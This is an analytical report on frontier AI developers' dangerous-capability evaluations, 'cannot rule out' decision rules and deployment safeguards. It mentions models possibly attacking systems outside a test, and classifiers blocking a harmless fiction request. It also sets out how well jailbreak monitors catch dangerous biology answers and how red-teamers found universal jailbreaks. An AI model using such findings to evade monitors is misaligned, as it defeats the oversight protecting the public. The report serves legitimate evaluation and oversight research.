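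OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". A lower bound cannot by itself show that a model is below a threshold, so the developer also needs some estimate of how much better the model could do than it did in the tests.

Meta underestimated this gap in its CyberSecEval 2 cybersecurity tests. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, were exploring whether language models could find software flaws systematically, as a human researcher does. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a set of tools for this and repeated two groups of Meta's tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* reports that the best score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 on one group, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the other.

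Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that the model was dangerous. They described the work as fairly basic and said that solving isolated puzzles was very different from carrying out offensive security research independently. Stein-Perlman agreed that the model lacked the dangerous ability, but objected that Meta had reached this conclusion from tests that could not support it. He noted elsewhere that Meta later listed the lack of tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

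His example from Anthropic uses RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Google also uses. On part of the set, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 and the model before it, known as Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. METR had obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, more than twice what Anthropic got from either model. The fairest comparison is between 0.21 and 0.51, since both scores belong to the same model.

Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allowed that there might be a good reason. METR may instead have calculated its scores differently, and what happened to Google's score on the same tasks suggests that the method of calculation can make a large difference.

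### How much repeated attempts matter

According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench, based on single attempts, and later changed it to about 0.72 by counting several attempts. The May version of the model card lists 0.73, and Google wrote there only that it had recalculated the figure using METR's methodology. Nothing in the card suggests that the model had changed.

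The conclusion did not change either. Google still judged the model to be "far from matching human performance", and the corrected card gives its average as roughly 10 to 30 per cent of what human experts achieve. That average may be compatible with the recalculated score, since the average attempt can be poor while the best of several is good, and a score of 1 stands for one human-written solution, not the best that experts can do. But a reader can't tell how high the recalculated score would have had to be to change Google's conclusion. Google's later models have scored above 1 without reaching its unpublished alert threshold.

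A simple calculation shows why attempts matter. Suppose that a model has a 15 per cent chance of solving a task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 20 per cent. So it has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. (This is not how Google got from 0.15 to 0.73, because RE-Bench measures how good a solution is, not just whether the model found one.)

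Real attempts are not independent in this way. A model that always solves the same 15 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest also averages 15 per cent, but giving it ten attempts does not raise its score. Deep Research fell between these two cases. With web access, it solved 29.6 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges in a single attempt and 70 per cent within 12 attempts. If each attempt at every challenge had had an independent 29.6 per cent chance of success, it would have solved more than 98 per cent within 12. A reader cannot work out the score for many attempts from the score for one, so developers have to report both.

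Whether a model's success on one attempt or across several matters more depends on how easily a user can recognise a successful attempt. An AI researcher can time ten versions of a program and keep the fastest, and a hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Someone following instructions for growing a virus may need weeks of laboratory work to learn that they were wrong, so ten different answers are less useful. Stein-Perlman's complaint about single attempts concerned AI research, where it is strongest. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily.

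### The limits of the analysis, and the replies

Stein-Perlman called his elicitation examples "cherry-picked" and said that public information did not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that large underestimates have happened, but not how common they are, so his broader claim that reported capabilities are substantially weaker than the true ones is more of an informed guess. He also saw only what the companies had published, and he accepted that some of their unexplained choices might be justified.

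Developers also have a reasonable defence for setting thresholds very high. Most of these tests involve short, well-defined tasks, while a real attack or research project may take months and require the model to remember and learn from its earlier work. A model might beat experts on the short tasks and still be of limited use over the whole project. A developer that believes this can reasonably release a model with strong scores, but it has to make the argument in the card and say which longer task would worry it.

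None of the three companies seems to have answered Stein-Perlman publicly point by point. Google did respond to earlier criticism that its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card was too thin. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family" (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*). One critic worried that this could leave specialised versions, such as those adapted for cybersecurity, without results of their own. Reed and his co-authors sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams, invited objections and considered any disagreements before publishing in October 2025.

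### What has changed since June 2025

The October comparison tested part of Stein-Perlman's complaint more systematically by applying a reporting standard called STREAM to the biology and chemistry tests for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently and settled their differences with a third, although only one analyst made the first assessment of Gemini. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one company, and another eight were partly met by at least one.

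No company met the other seven. One of these requires the developer to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and that column has the most gaps in the table above. No company fully described its elicitation or gave a sample question. Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests but doesn't explain how they combine. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers publish in advance a non-binding example of results that would signal a higher risk. This would be a modest step for companies that prefer to judge all the evidence together, and it would let outsiders see when a company had changed its mind.

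The study's findings are narrow because it covers only three documents and leaves out trials with human participants. But the researchers chose some of the most detailed documents available, so the gaps were probably not smaller elsewhere. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

More detailed reporting does not necessarily bring better reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with a high level of detail and more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman could not work out which of them led Anthropic to place the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold. The type of test also matters. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's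 biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These sets make it easy to compare companies, but models saturate them quickly and it is unclear what high scores mean for real risk.

For their most capable models, the companies soon stopped making the claim about biology that Stein-Perlman had criticised. Instead, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, they conceded that these models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. This does not prove that o3 had already crossed the threshold, because the newer models were more capable. But it does mean that tracing test results to a developer's conclusion now matters most for other risks and for smaller models, where developers still argue that the ability is absent.

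Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and that OpenAI expected some upcoming models might reach High. GPT-5's score is far below the 59 per cent that OpenAI had reported for o3, an older model, on professional-level challenges. OpenAI had almost certainly changed the challenges or the settings, so the o3 score is not directly comparable with the later ones.

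Google DeepMind later published attempt counts for Gemini 3 Pro. Similar counts in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card would have prevented much of the confusion over the figures 0.15 and 0.73.

Anthropic has since published advice on building safety evaluations. As Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and warned that seemingly minor design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, can change the results. For o3 in virology, the design choice that mattered was whether to ask for one correct answer or all of them. Anthropic recommends that developers decide what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human experts, and report their uncertainty and test settings. If it follows this advice in its own system cards, outsiders will find it easier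 to judge the elicitation. Deciding what score would be too high is a separate step, and Ryan's account does not mention a recommendation to publish that score.

Anthropic also said that, after incidents of its own, it had temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. Google had already removed two RE-Bench tasks and several hacking challenges for a similar reason. These precautions are sensible when a model might attack something outside the test, but they make a low score harder to interpret because real users can give the model the access that the testers withheld.

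## What "cannot rule out" means as a rule for deciding

Sometimes a developer cannot show that its model is below a threshold, but has not shown that it is above it either. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4". It released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which the same card covers, with only the baseline safeguards because it had determined that Sonnet was below the threshold.

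### Who has to prove what

This follows from the burden of proof Anthropic had accepted in its policy. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's announcement accompanying the release, restates that the stronger safeguards apply even if the company has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below a threshold. Inconclusive tests therefore lead to stricter safeguards, whereas without this rule a developer could leave a model on light safeguards until tests showed it to be dangerous.

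Besides rule-out evaluations, Anthropic uses rule-in evaluations, which have a higher bar because a model that passes one has shown that it has the dangerous ability. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations, since rule-in evaluations are harder to run and typically need trials with human participants. A developer says that it cannot rule out the danger when a model does too well on the rule-out tests to show that it lacks the ability, but not well enough on the rule-in tests to show that it has it.

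A developer can say it "cannot rule out" a danger without having any evidence of one. A company that had never tested its model could not rule anything out either. Readers have to look at the results to find out whether testers found something alarming or had no test that could reassure them.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. It has one test. Dangerous models pass the test 90 per cent of the time, and harmless ones pass it 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because it overlaps with ordinary biology. (Passing is the worrying result here, and all the numbers are invented.)

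Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 180 of those would pass. Of the 800 harmless models, 320 would pass. So 180 of the 500 models that pass are dangerous, and a pass raises the probability of danger from 20 to 36 per cent. Only 20 of the 500 models that fail are dangerous, so a fail lowers it to 4 per cent. In general, the probability of danger after a pass is pd / (pd + (1 − p)h), where p is the starting probability, d is the share of dangerous models that pass and h is the share of harmless models that pass.

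On a saturated test, dangerous and harmless models pass equally often, so d and h are equal and cancel out. The probability stays at 20 per cent even if the model gets every question right.

To decide, the developer also has to compare the cost of safeguards with the harm they would prevent. Suppose safeguards would prevent all the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and that this harm is twenty times as large as their cost. Measured in units of that cost, the expected loss is 20p without safeguards, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and 1 with them. The two are equal when p is 5 per cent, so the developer should apply safeguards whenever p is higher than that. This means applying them after a pass (36 per cent), after a saturated test (20 per cent) or without a test (20 per cent), and leaving them off only after a fail (4 per cent).

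The starting probability matters as much as the test. If it were 40 per cent, a fail would lower it only to 10 per cent, and the developer would still need the safeguards. With these pass rates and costs, the test can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 2 and 24 per cent. That probability presumably rises as models improve in general, so a fail that was once enough for a developer to go without the safeguards may no longer be enough.

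Developers publish only some of these quantities, usually their test results and sometimes the score that would worry them. Nobody can directly measure how often dangerous models would pass, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous. A reader can roughly estimate how often harmless models pass from the results of older models, but has to trust the developer's judgment that those models were harmless. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic does not publish the starting probability, the relative severity of the two kinds of error, or the cut-off. It says that its best estimates of how test results translate into real-world risk "rely on a probabilistic model", but it does not give the estimates.

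### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began making the decision before it had the final results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold for baseline safeguards to be sufficient, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its "next, most advanced model" the stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected that getting them right would take practice.

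This makes the role of the tests harder to judge. Anthropic also cites the results to justify the stronger safeguards, saying that Opus did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7. But if Anthropic had already chosen ASL-3 for its next flagship, a low score might not have changed the release. Only a result suggesting that Opus needed the still stricter ASL-4 Standard would certainly have mattered.

Anthropic also describes the choice in two ways. In the announcement, it writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "allows us to err on the side of caution", as if ASL-3 were optional. In the system card, it lists the ASL-3 Standard under "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4". The second description fits the rule better, because a company that cannot show that its model is far enough below the threshold has no choice. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

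At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote a report, which the separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised. The tests covered several snapshots from different points in training, including some without the usual training against harmful answers. The report to the decision-makers contained every score from every snapshot, while the public card mostly gives results for the final model. So the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have seen higher scores than outsiders can.

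The threshold at issue covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured a model's help to beginners against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. It ran its own tests only in biology. For chemical risks, it relied on the British and American government institutes that test AI. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish. An outsider can therefore check only the biological part of the determination.

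### The uplift trial and the other biology tests

The test closest to the threshold was a trial with human participants. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the steps such a project would need.

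The control group scored 25 per cent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. Anthropic measures uplift by dividing a group's average score by the control group's, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet and 2.53 for Opus. All the participants made critical mistakes, so none of the plans would have worked as written. Anthropic had worked out beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

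Opus was therefore inside the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company wrote that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This was sensible given the size of the groups. Anthropic reports a range of plus or minus 13 points around the control group's average of 25 per cent. If that average had been 22.5 per cent, the same Opus score would have given an uplift of 2.8. But the company does not say how close a result must be to prevent it from ruling out ASL-3, so readers cannot tell whether an uplift of 2.2 would have led to the same decision.

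The other tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Score that would worry Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Above 2.8 is no longer acceptable; 5 adds significant risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average, 22.1% | Above it | Above it |
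| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | One complete, workable design | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, laboratory questions | Human level on all four parts | Near human level on three | Human level on three |

The two long virology tasks required a model to work through a complex process from beginning to end, including design and laboratory instructions. The scores come from five attempts. Opus went past the 80 per cent mark on one of them, which is the nearest thing in the card to positive evidence of the dangerous ability. The virology questions are an example of the saturated test in the arithmetic above. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on them, so another high score provided very little information.

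Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic therefore had some evidence that Opus was more dangerous than earlier models, but did not know whether it was dangerous enough to cross the threshold.

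### Ruling out the next level up

Before releasing Opus under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that the model did not need ASL-4, which is for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic was confident that Opus did not need it. An outside biosecurity expert judged that Opus was unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree, and all the models scored clearly below Anthropic's threshold for concern on four of six computational biology tasks.

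Anthropic was more careful about a set of "creative biology" questions, on which Opus averaged 45 per cent and Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 41. It treated the similar scores as only weak evidence that Opus was no great advance, because comparing each model with the one before can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which many small steps hide the crossing of a threshold.

Critics asked how Anthropic could rule out a level that it had not defined. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and objects that the May 2025 policy contains no public definition. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The system card does describe the kind of help that would call for ASL-4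 safeguards, so the determination had some content, but Anthropic concedes there that its work on this was "still preliminary".

### What separated Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic needed a stronger argument for Sonnet than for Opus because it claimed to have ruled out the danger for Sonnet. In a footnote, Anthropic lists what set Opus apart: it was better at the virus acquisition tasks, more worrying in conversations with experts, and better at using tools and working through long tasks. Sonnet's improvements, by contrast, "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern".

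The results only partly support this. The uplift trial separates the two models by 21 percentage points, and the specialists' assessments also separate them. But the two models had the same score on the weapons knowledge questions. On both long virology tasks, Sonnet scored above 50 per cent, the threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled the ability out. The company had said that a score between 50 and 80 per cent calls for additional evaluation. It commented that Sonnet "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but a model has to score below the rule-out threshold to be cleared by the test.

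The additional evaluation may have been the uplift trial and the expert conversations, though Anthropic does not say so. The trial also had a weakness, because its participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the determination.

Much of the remaining argument is that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus and not much better than Sonnet 3.7. Zach Stein-Perlman objected on AI Lab Watch that being less capable than Opus does not show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is more useful, since Anthropic had already judged that model safe enough, but it invites the frog-boiling problem the company had identified in its creative biology test, where small increases between models can add up to a large one. Sonnet 4 may well have been below the threshold,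 but the published results make that likely at best, and Anthropic had set out to rule the danger out.

### The two "absurd" thresholds

Stein-Perlman also complained that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its test thresholds meant. He called the thresholds for the uplift trial and the weapons knowledge questions absurd. His footnote on this gives no reasons and refers readers to his other site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, but anyone can find problems in the system card.

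In the uplift trial, no model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper limit, which marked significant added risk. The control group scored 25 per cent, so an uplift of 5 would have required an average of 125 per cent. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required 105 per cent if it means the difference between the two averages. Anthropic may have expected the control group to do worse, since a group with perfect plans would have met both limits exactly if the control group had scored 20 per cent. A model could have reached the lower limit of 2.8, which corresponded to a score of 70 per cent, and this was the limit that mattered for ruling the danger out.

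For the weapons knowledge questions, Anthropic would have worried only if a model did at least as well as experts with relevant doctorates on 27 of the 33 questions. A model as good as those experts might win about half the time, as Opus and Sonnet both did. The threshold therefore required a model considerably better than an expert, although the danger was that a beginner would get expert help. Anthropic could answer that knowing the right facts is a small part of building a weapon. That would be another reason to give the test little weight, besides the human grading, which the company considered unreliable, but it wouldn't explain why the threshold should be 27.

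Another of Stein-Perlman's footnotes concerns LAB-Bench, the set of laboratory questions. AI Lab Watch points out that when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it declared this test saturated and no longer considered it valid for ruling anything out. Three months later, Anthropic reported that the Claude 4 models were below the test's threshold, without mentioning its earlier view. Both models were still well short of human level at interpreting figures, and Anthropic had not given them search or bioinformatics tools for this test.

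A commenter on his post, Noosphere89, accepted that very high thresholds could be defended on the grounds that short tests reveal little about long projects, but found it hard to see why, on that view, Anthropic thought one model might be dangerous and the other was not. This goes a little too far, since the gap between the two models in the uplift trial was large enough for a line between them to make sense, although Anthropic had not said where that line was.

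### The case for acting before there is proof

The best argument for the rule is that proof may take too long. Anthropic says the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A company that insisted on proof would have to delay each release or accept the risk while testing continued. And because a biological attack could spread far beyond its target, underestimating a model's capabilities would be much worse than overestimating them.

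Mistakes in the cautious direction are also easier to undo. The main new safeguard on Opus was a set of classifiers, smaller programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that these would sometimes block legitimate questions and would need what it called a moderate amount of extra computing power. It offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, and said it might return to the baseline safeguards if it found that Opus did not need the stronger ones.

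Epoch AI accepted this reasoning but doubted the evidence. It concluded that existing tests did not strongly support the claim that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still found Anthropic "largely justified" in its precaution, because the tests made the danger plausible without settling whether it was real. In the worked example's terms, a probability can be far below 50 per cent and still exceed the cut-off.

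Not all of the costs were small. ASL-3 also required protection against theft, for which Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, and the company called the safeguards a significant investment. It would probably have needed most of them for a later model anyway. More importantly, the argument depends on having a remedy that does little harm. Withholding a model altogether would do much more. If missing the danger were only twice as bad as acting cautiously, the cut-off would be 50 per cent, and "cannot rule out" would be a poor reason to act.

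### How much doubt is enough, and for how long

The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't state how much doubt is acceptable. Nobody can rule out anything completely, so the company must mean that some probability is too high to accept. Anthropic's adverbs suggest this. It writes in the card that it could not "clearly" or "conclusively" rule out the danger, and its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) uses "confidently". None of these words specifies whether the company would accept a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance.

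A developer could fairly object that an exact cut-off would be false precision, since nobody knows the starting probability or how well the tests work. But Anthropic could still have said which results would have put Opus below the line, or Sonnet above it. For the uplift trial, this would have revealed nothing sensitive, because Anthropic had already published both limits.

Without such a statement, Anthropic has a lot of discretion over when the rule applies. It decided in advance to apply safeguards to its next flagship, Opus, and then found that the smaller model did not need them. Anthropic might reply that it withheld some thresholds and results because they were sensitive, and that it shared its complete assessment with outside testers. The testers could then object, but the public cannot tell whether they did. Anthropic does not always use this discretion in its own interest, since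 it adopted the safeguards for Opus before it was sure the model needed them.

Anthropic also named no test for lifting the safeguards, saying only that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus had not crossed the threshold. In the worked example, a model that passes the test has a 36 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability falls to about 9 per cent, which is still above the cut-off. It would have to fail a third before the developer could lift the safeguards. So lifting a precaution takes more evidence than avoiding it would have taken, and a developer with a cheap safeguard has little reason to gather that evidence. In September 2025, Anthropic was still describing the safeguards on Opus as precautionary.

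Better evidence would probably have to come from a laboratory, as Epoch AI also thought. Anthropic had run a small pilot study in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. But both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical laboratory skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. The company was helping to pay for a larger study with harder tasks. If the participants without AI do well in that one too, a finding of no uplift will be only partly reassuring, because beginners would need less help than Anthropic had assumed.

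## Comparing precautionary designations and the safeguards they switched on

After Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also conceded, in July and August 2025, that their strongest models might help someone make a biological weapon. A year later OpenAI said much the same about hacking. Once a developer concedes this, the case for release rests on the filters, monitors and security around the model. If developers report these safeguards less fully than test scores, the public has less evidence just when more depends on it.

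The table compares the designations. It takes the wording for OpenAI's models from four of the company's publications: the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a statement of 7 August 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4, it relies on Zach Stein-Perlman's second analysis, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, and on the Future of Life Institute's list of Grok 4's tests.

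| Model, date and domain | Wording | Evidence cited | Safeguards | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025, biology and chemistry | "we do not have definitive evidence", but "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach" | A small advance on models already "on the cusp" | Refusal training, two monitors, account bans, security controls | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Might have dangerous abilities (Stein-Perlman's summary) | Biology scores generally at or above human level (his summary of all four companies) | Classifiers, basic security | None in his account |
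| Grok 4, August 2025, biology and chemistry | Might have dangerous abilities (his summary) | Four sets of test questions | "Filters", refusals, security | None in his account |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026, cybersecurity | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Internal tests and expert assessments, without scores | Isolation, encryption, monitoring, a pause on work that did not comply | Further testing, implied by "at this time" |
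| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026, cybersecurity | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Hacking benchmarks, and attacks on a real browser and operating system | The same, plus refusal training, misuse monitors and restricted access | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026, biology and chemistry | "precautionarily treated as High" | Three of four tests above the company's marks | Refusal training, monitors, account bans | Laboratory studies of uplift |

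### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a remote computer. It belongs to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold for biology three months earlier.

The written tests hardly changed in those three months. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the best score on faulty laboratory protocols, but still did worse than the median expert. (OpenAI also lowered o3's score on this test after further work to exclude contaminated results, so the one version of o3 that had beaten the median in April no longer did.)

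SecureBio, an outside tester, found a larger difference. ChatGPT agent was roughly as good as o3 on most tasks but better when it had to find and combine many sources. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, ChatGPT agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison.

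OpenAI justified the designation by writing that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. Anthropic had described this frog-boiling problem two months before, and OpenAI dealt with it sensibly by acting before any single test result required it to. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. A colleague said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". But outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's reasoning why the line fell between o3 and ChatGPT agent, or what could move a later model back below it. OpenAI used almost identical wording for GPT-5 that August.

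By September 2026 OpenAI had filled part of this gap. For each of its four High-level biology tests, it gives a score that would suggest a model has crossed the threshold, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of them. Astra scored 63 per cent on the tacit knowledge questions, below the mark of 80, and passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90. This is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a model that has learned to refuse, but it can also make a more cautious model look more capable. OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training. It added that further laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion", which makes this the only entry in the table with an explicit way for the designation to be reversed.

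### How well the safeguards on ChatGPT agent worked

OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse of ChatGPT agent in some detail. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added two monitors. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the answers in them are too dangerous to show.

On prompts written by experienced testers with relevant doctorates, the model gave a safe answer 88 per cent of the time without help from the monitors. The first monitor recognised 96 per cent of biology conversations, and the second caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set. A dangerous answer is withheld only if both monitors work correctly. If those two rates applied to the same conversations and the errors were unrelated, the pair would catch about 80 per cent of dangerous answers (0.96 × 0.84). With the model's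 own refusals included, roughly 2 in 100 of the hardest requests would get through.

Real attackers could do better or worse than that. They can keep trying, and a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the monitors, but OpenAI bans accounts and expects building a weapon to take weeks or months of repeated questions. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give the institute the updated system to test further. FAR.AI, an outside research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours, but thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models.

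OpenAI also ran a trial in which people with no background in biology answered questions about making abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax, first with a search engine and then with the safeguarded ChatGPT agent. The average score on abrin was 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On anthrax, scores were about equal. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect and did not find one. It then cited the trial as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift" from piecing together harmless-looking answers. That overstates the result, because the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and each quiz lasted an hour while OpenAI's threat model covers a period of weeks.

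This is more than OpenAI had published about many of its capability tests, but as with those tests, it doesn't include a cut-off for an acceptable result. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a reader cannot tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion if the second monitor had caught 70 per cent, or 50.

The card covers protection against theft in two short paragraphs, which list types of control but give no test results. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and run the model without monitors. In a post on the release, *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to meet its own security standard for High models. He added that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

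### Four companies, two kinds of protection

Stein-Perlman's second analysis records the four companies' change of position on biology. It also covers whether extremists can misuse each company's model through the company's own service, and whether they can steal the model.

Stein-Perlman rated Anthropic best on misuse, followed by OpenAI. Both had published a reasonable plan based on classifiers and decent evidence that it was fairly robust, though neither had a complete safety case. Google DeepMind also used classifiers for Deep Think, but did not state in its report that they blocked bad answers, or how often. xAI said it had filters but did not explain what they were. It reported that, even with the filters off, its models answered no harmful requests by default and 1 per cent under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin,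 a nerve agent, though he acknowledged that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

xAI also followed an odd order with Grok 4, releasing the model in July and announcing in August that it had dangerous abilities and needed safeguards. The Future of Life Institute lists the biology and chemistry tests xAI ran but records no classification under a safety framework. Grok 4 therefore had a warning and some filters, but apparently no formal determination that an outsider could trace.

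He was harsher about theft. Security specialists grade protection on a scale where, roughly, SL3 should stop criminal groups and SL5 should stop states. He thought SL3 was right for the models of the time, since criminals might publish stolen weights.

| Company | What it claimed about theft | Stein-Perlman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, including organised criminals | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of many insiders is dubious |
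| OpenAI | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Nothing substantive published; probably a little above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Entirely credible, and too weak |
| xAI | Protection against "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible |

He objects to Anthropic's exclusion because outsiders can hack an insider's account, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many other people. The rating for OpenAI is, as he says, a guess. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, so even a truthful claim may look unsupported. They could still state which attackers they expect to stop, as Anthropic did, or have an auditor confirm their claims.

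His analysis mostly supports the suspicion that reporting gets thinner after a designation, though unevenly. The quality of the evidence on misuse depended on the company, but none of the four gave outsiders much to check on theft. Theft also worried him more, because he expected most of the danger to come from later, more powerful models and thought companies largely knew how to stop misuse through their own services.

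Filters can also interrupt harmless uses. A commenter on his post reported that Claude Opus had stopped in the middle of a reply about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The setting included genetically engineered people, and the commenter guessed that this had triggered the biology filter. Such errors do not appear to be rare in borderline cases, since about a third of what OpenAI's second monitor flagged in the hard test set was harmless.

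### Doubt without a safeguard to switch on

Like the American companies, the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported uncertainty in its evaluations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers and sorted them into three zones. Green means routine release is acceptable, yellow means a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means development or release should stop. The laboratory placed no model in the red zone for any risk, but in biology and chemistry it could not "definitively rule out the possibility that most models reside in the yellow zone".

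The yellow line is only an early warning, and the laboratory wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before it could claim more. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were uncertain about thresholds at which their own rules required stronger safeguards.

The bigger difference is that the laboratory was mostly testing other organisations' models, and 13 of the 18 were open, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can add a monitor to every copy, so "cannot rule out" works as a decision rule only while somebody still controls access to the model.

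### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to determination

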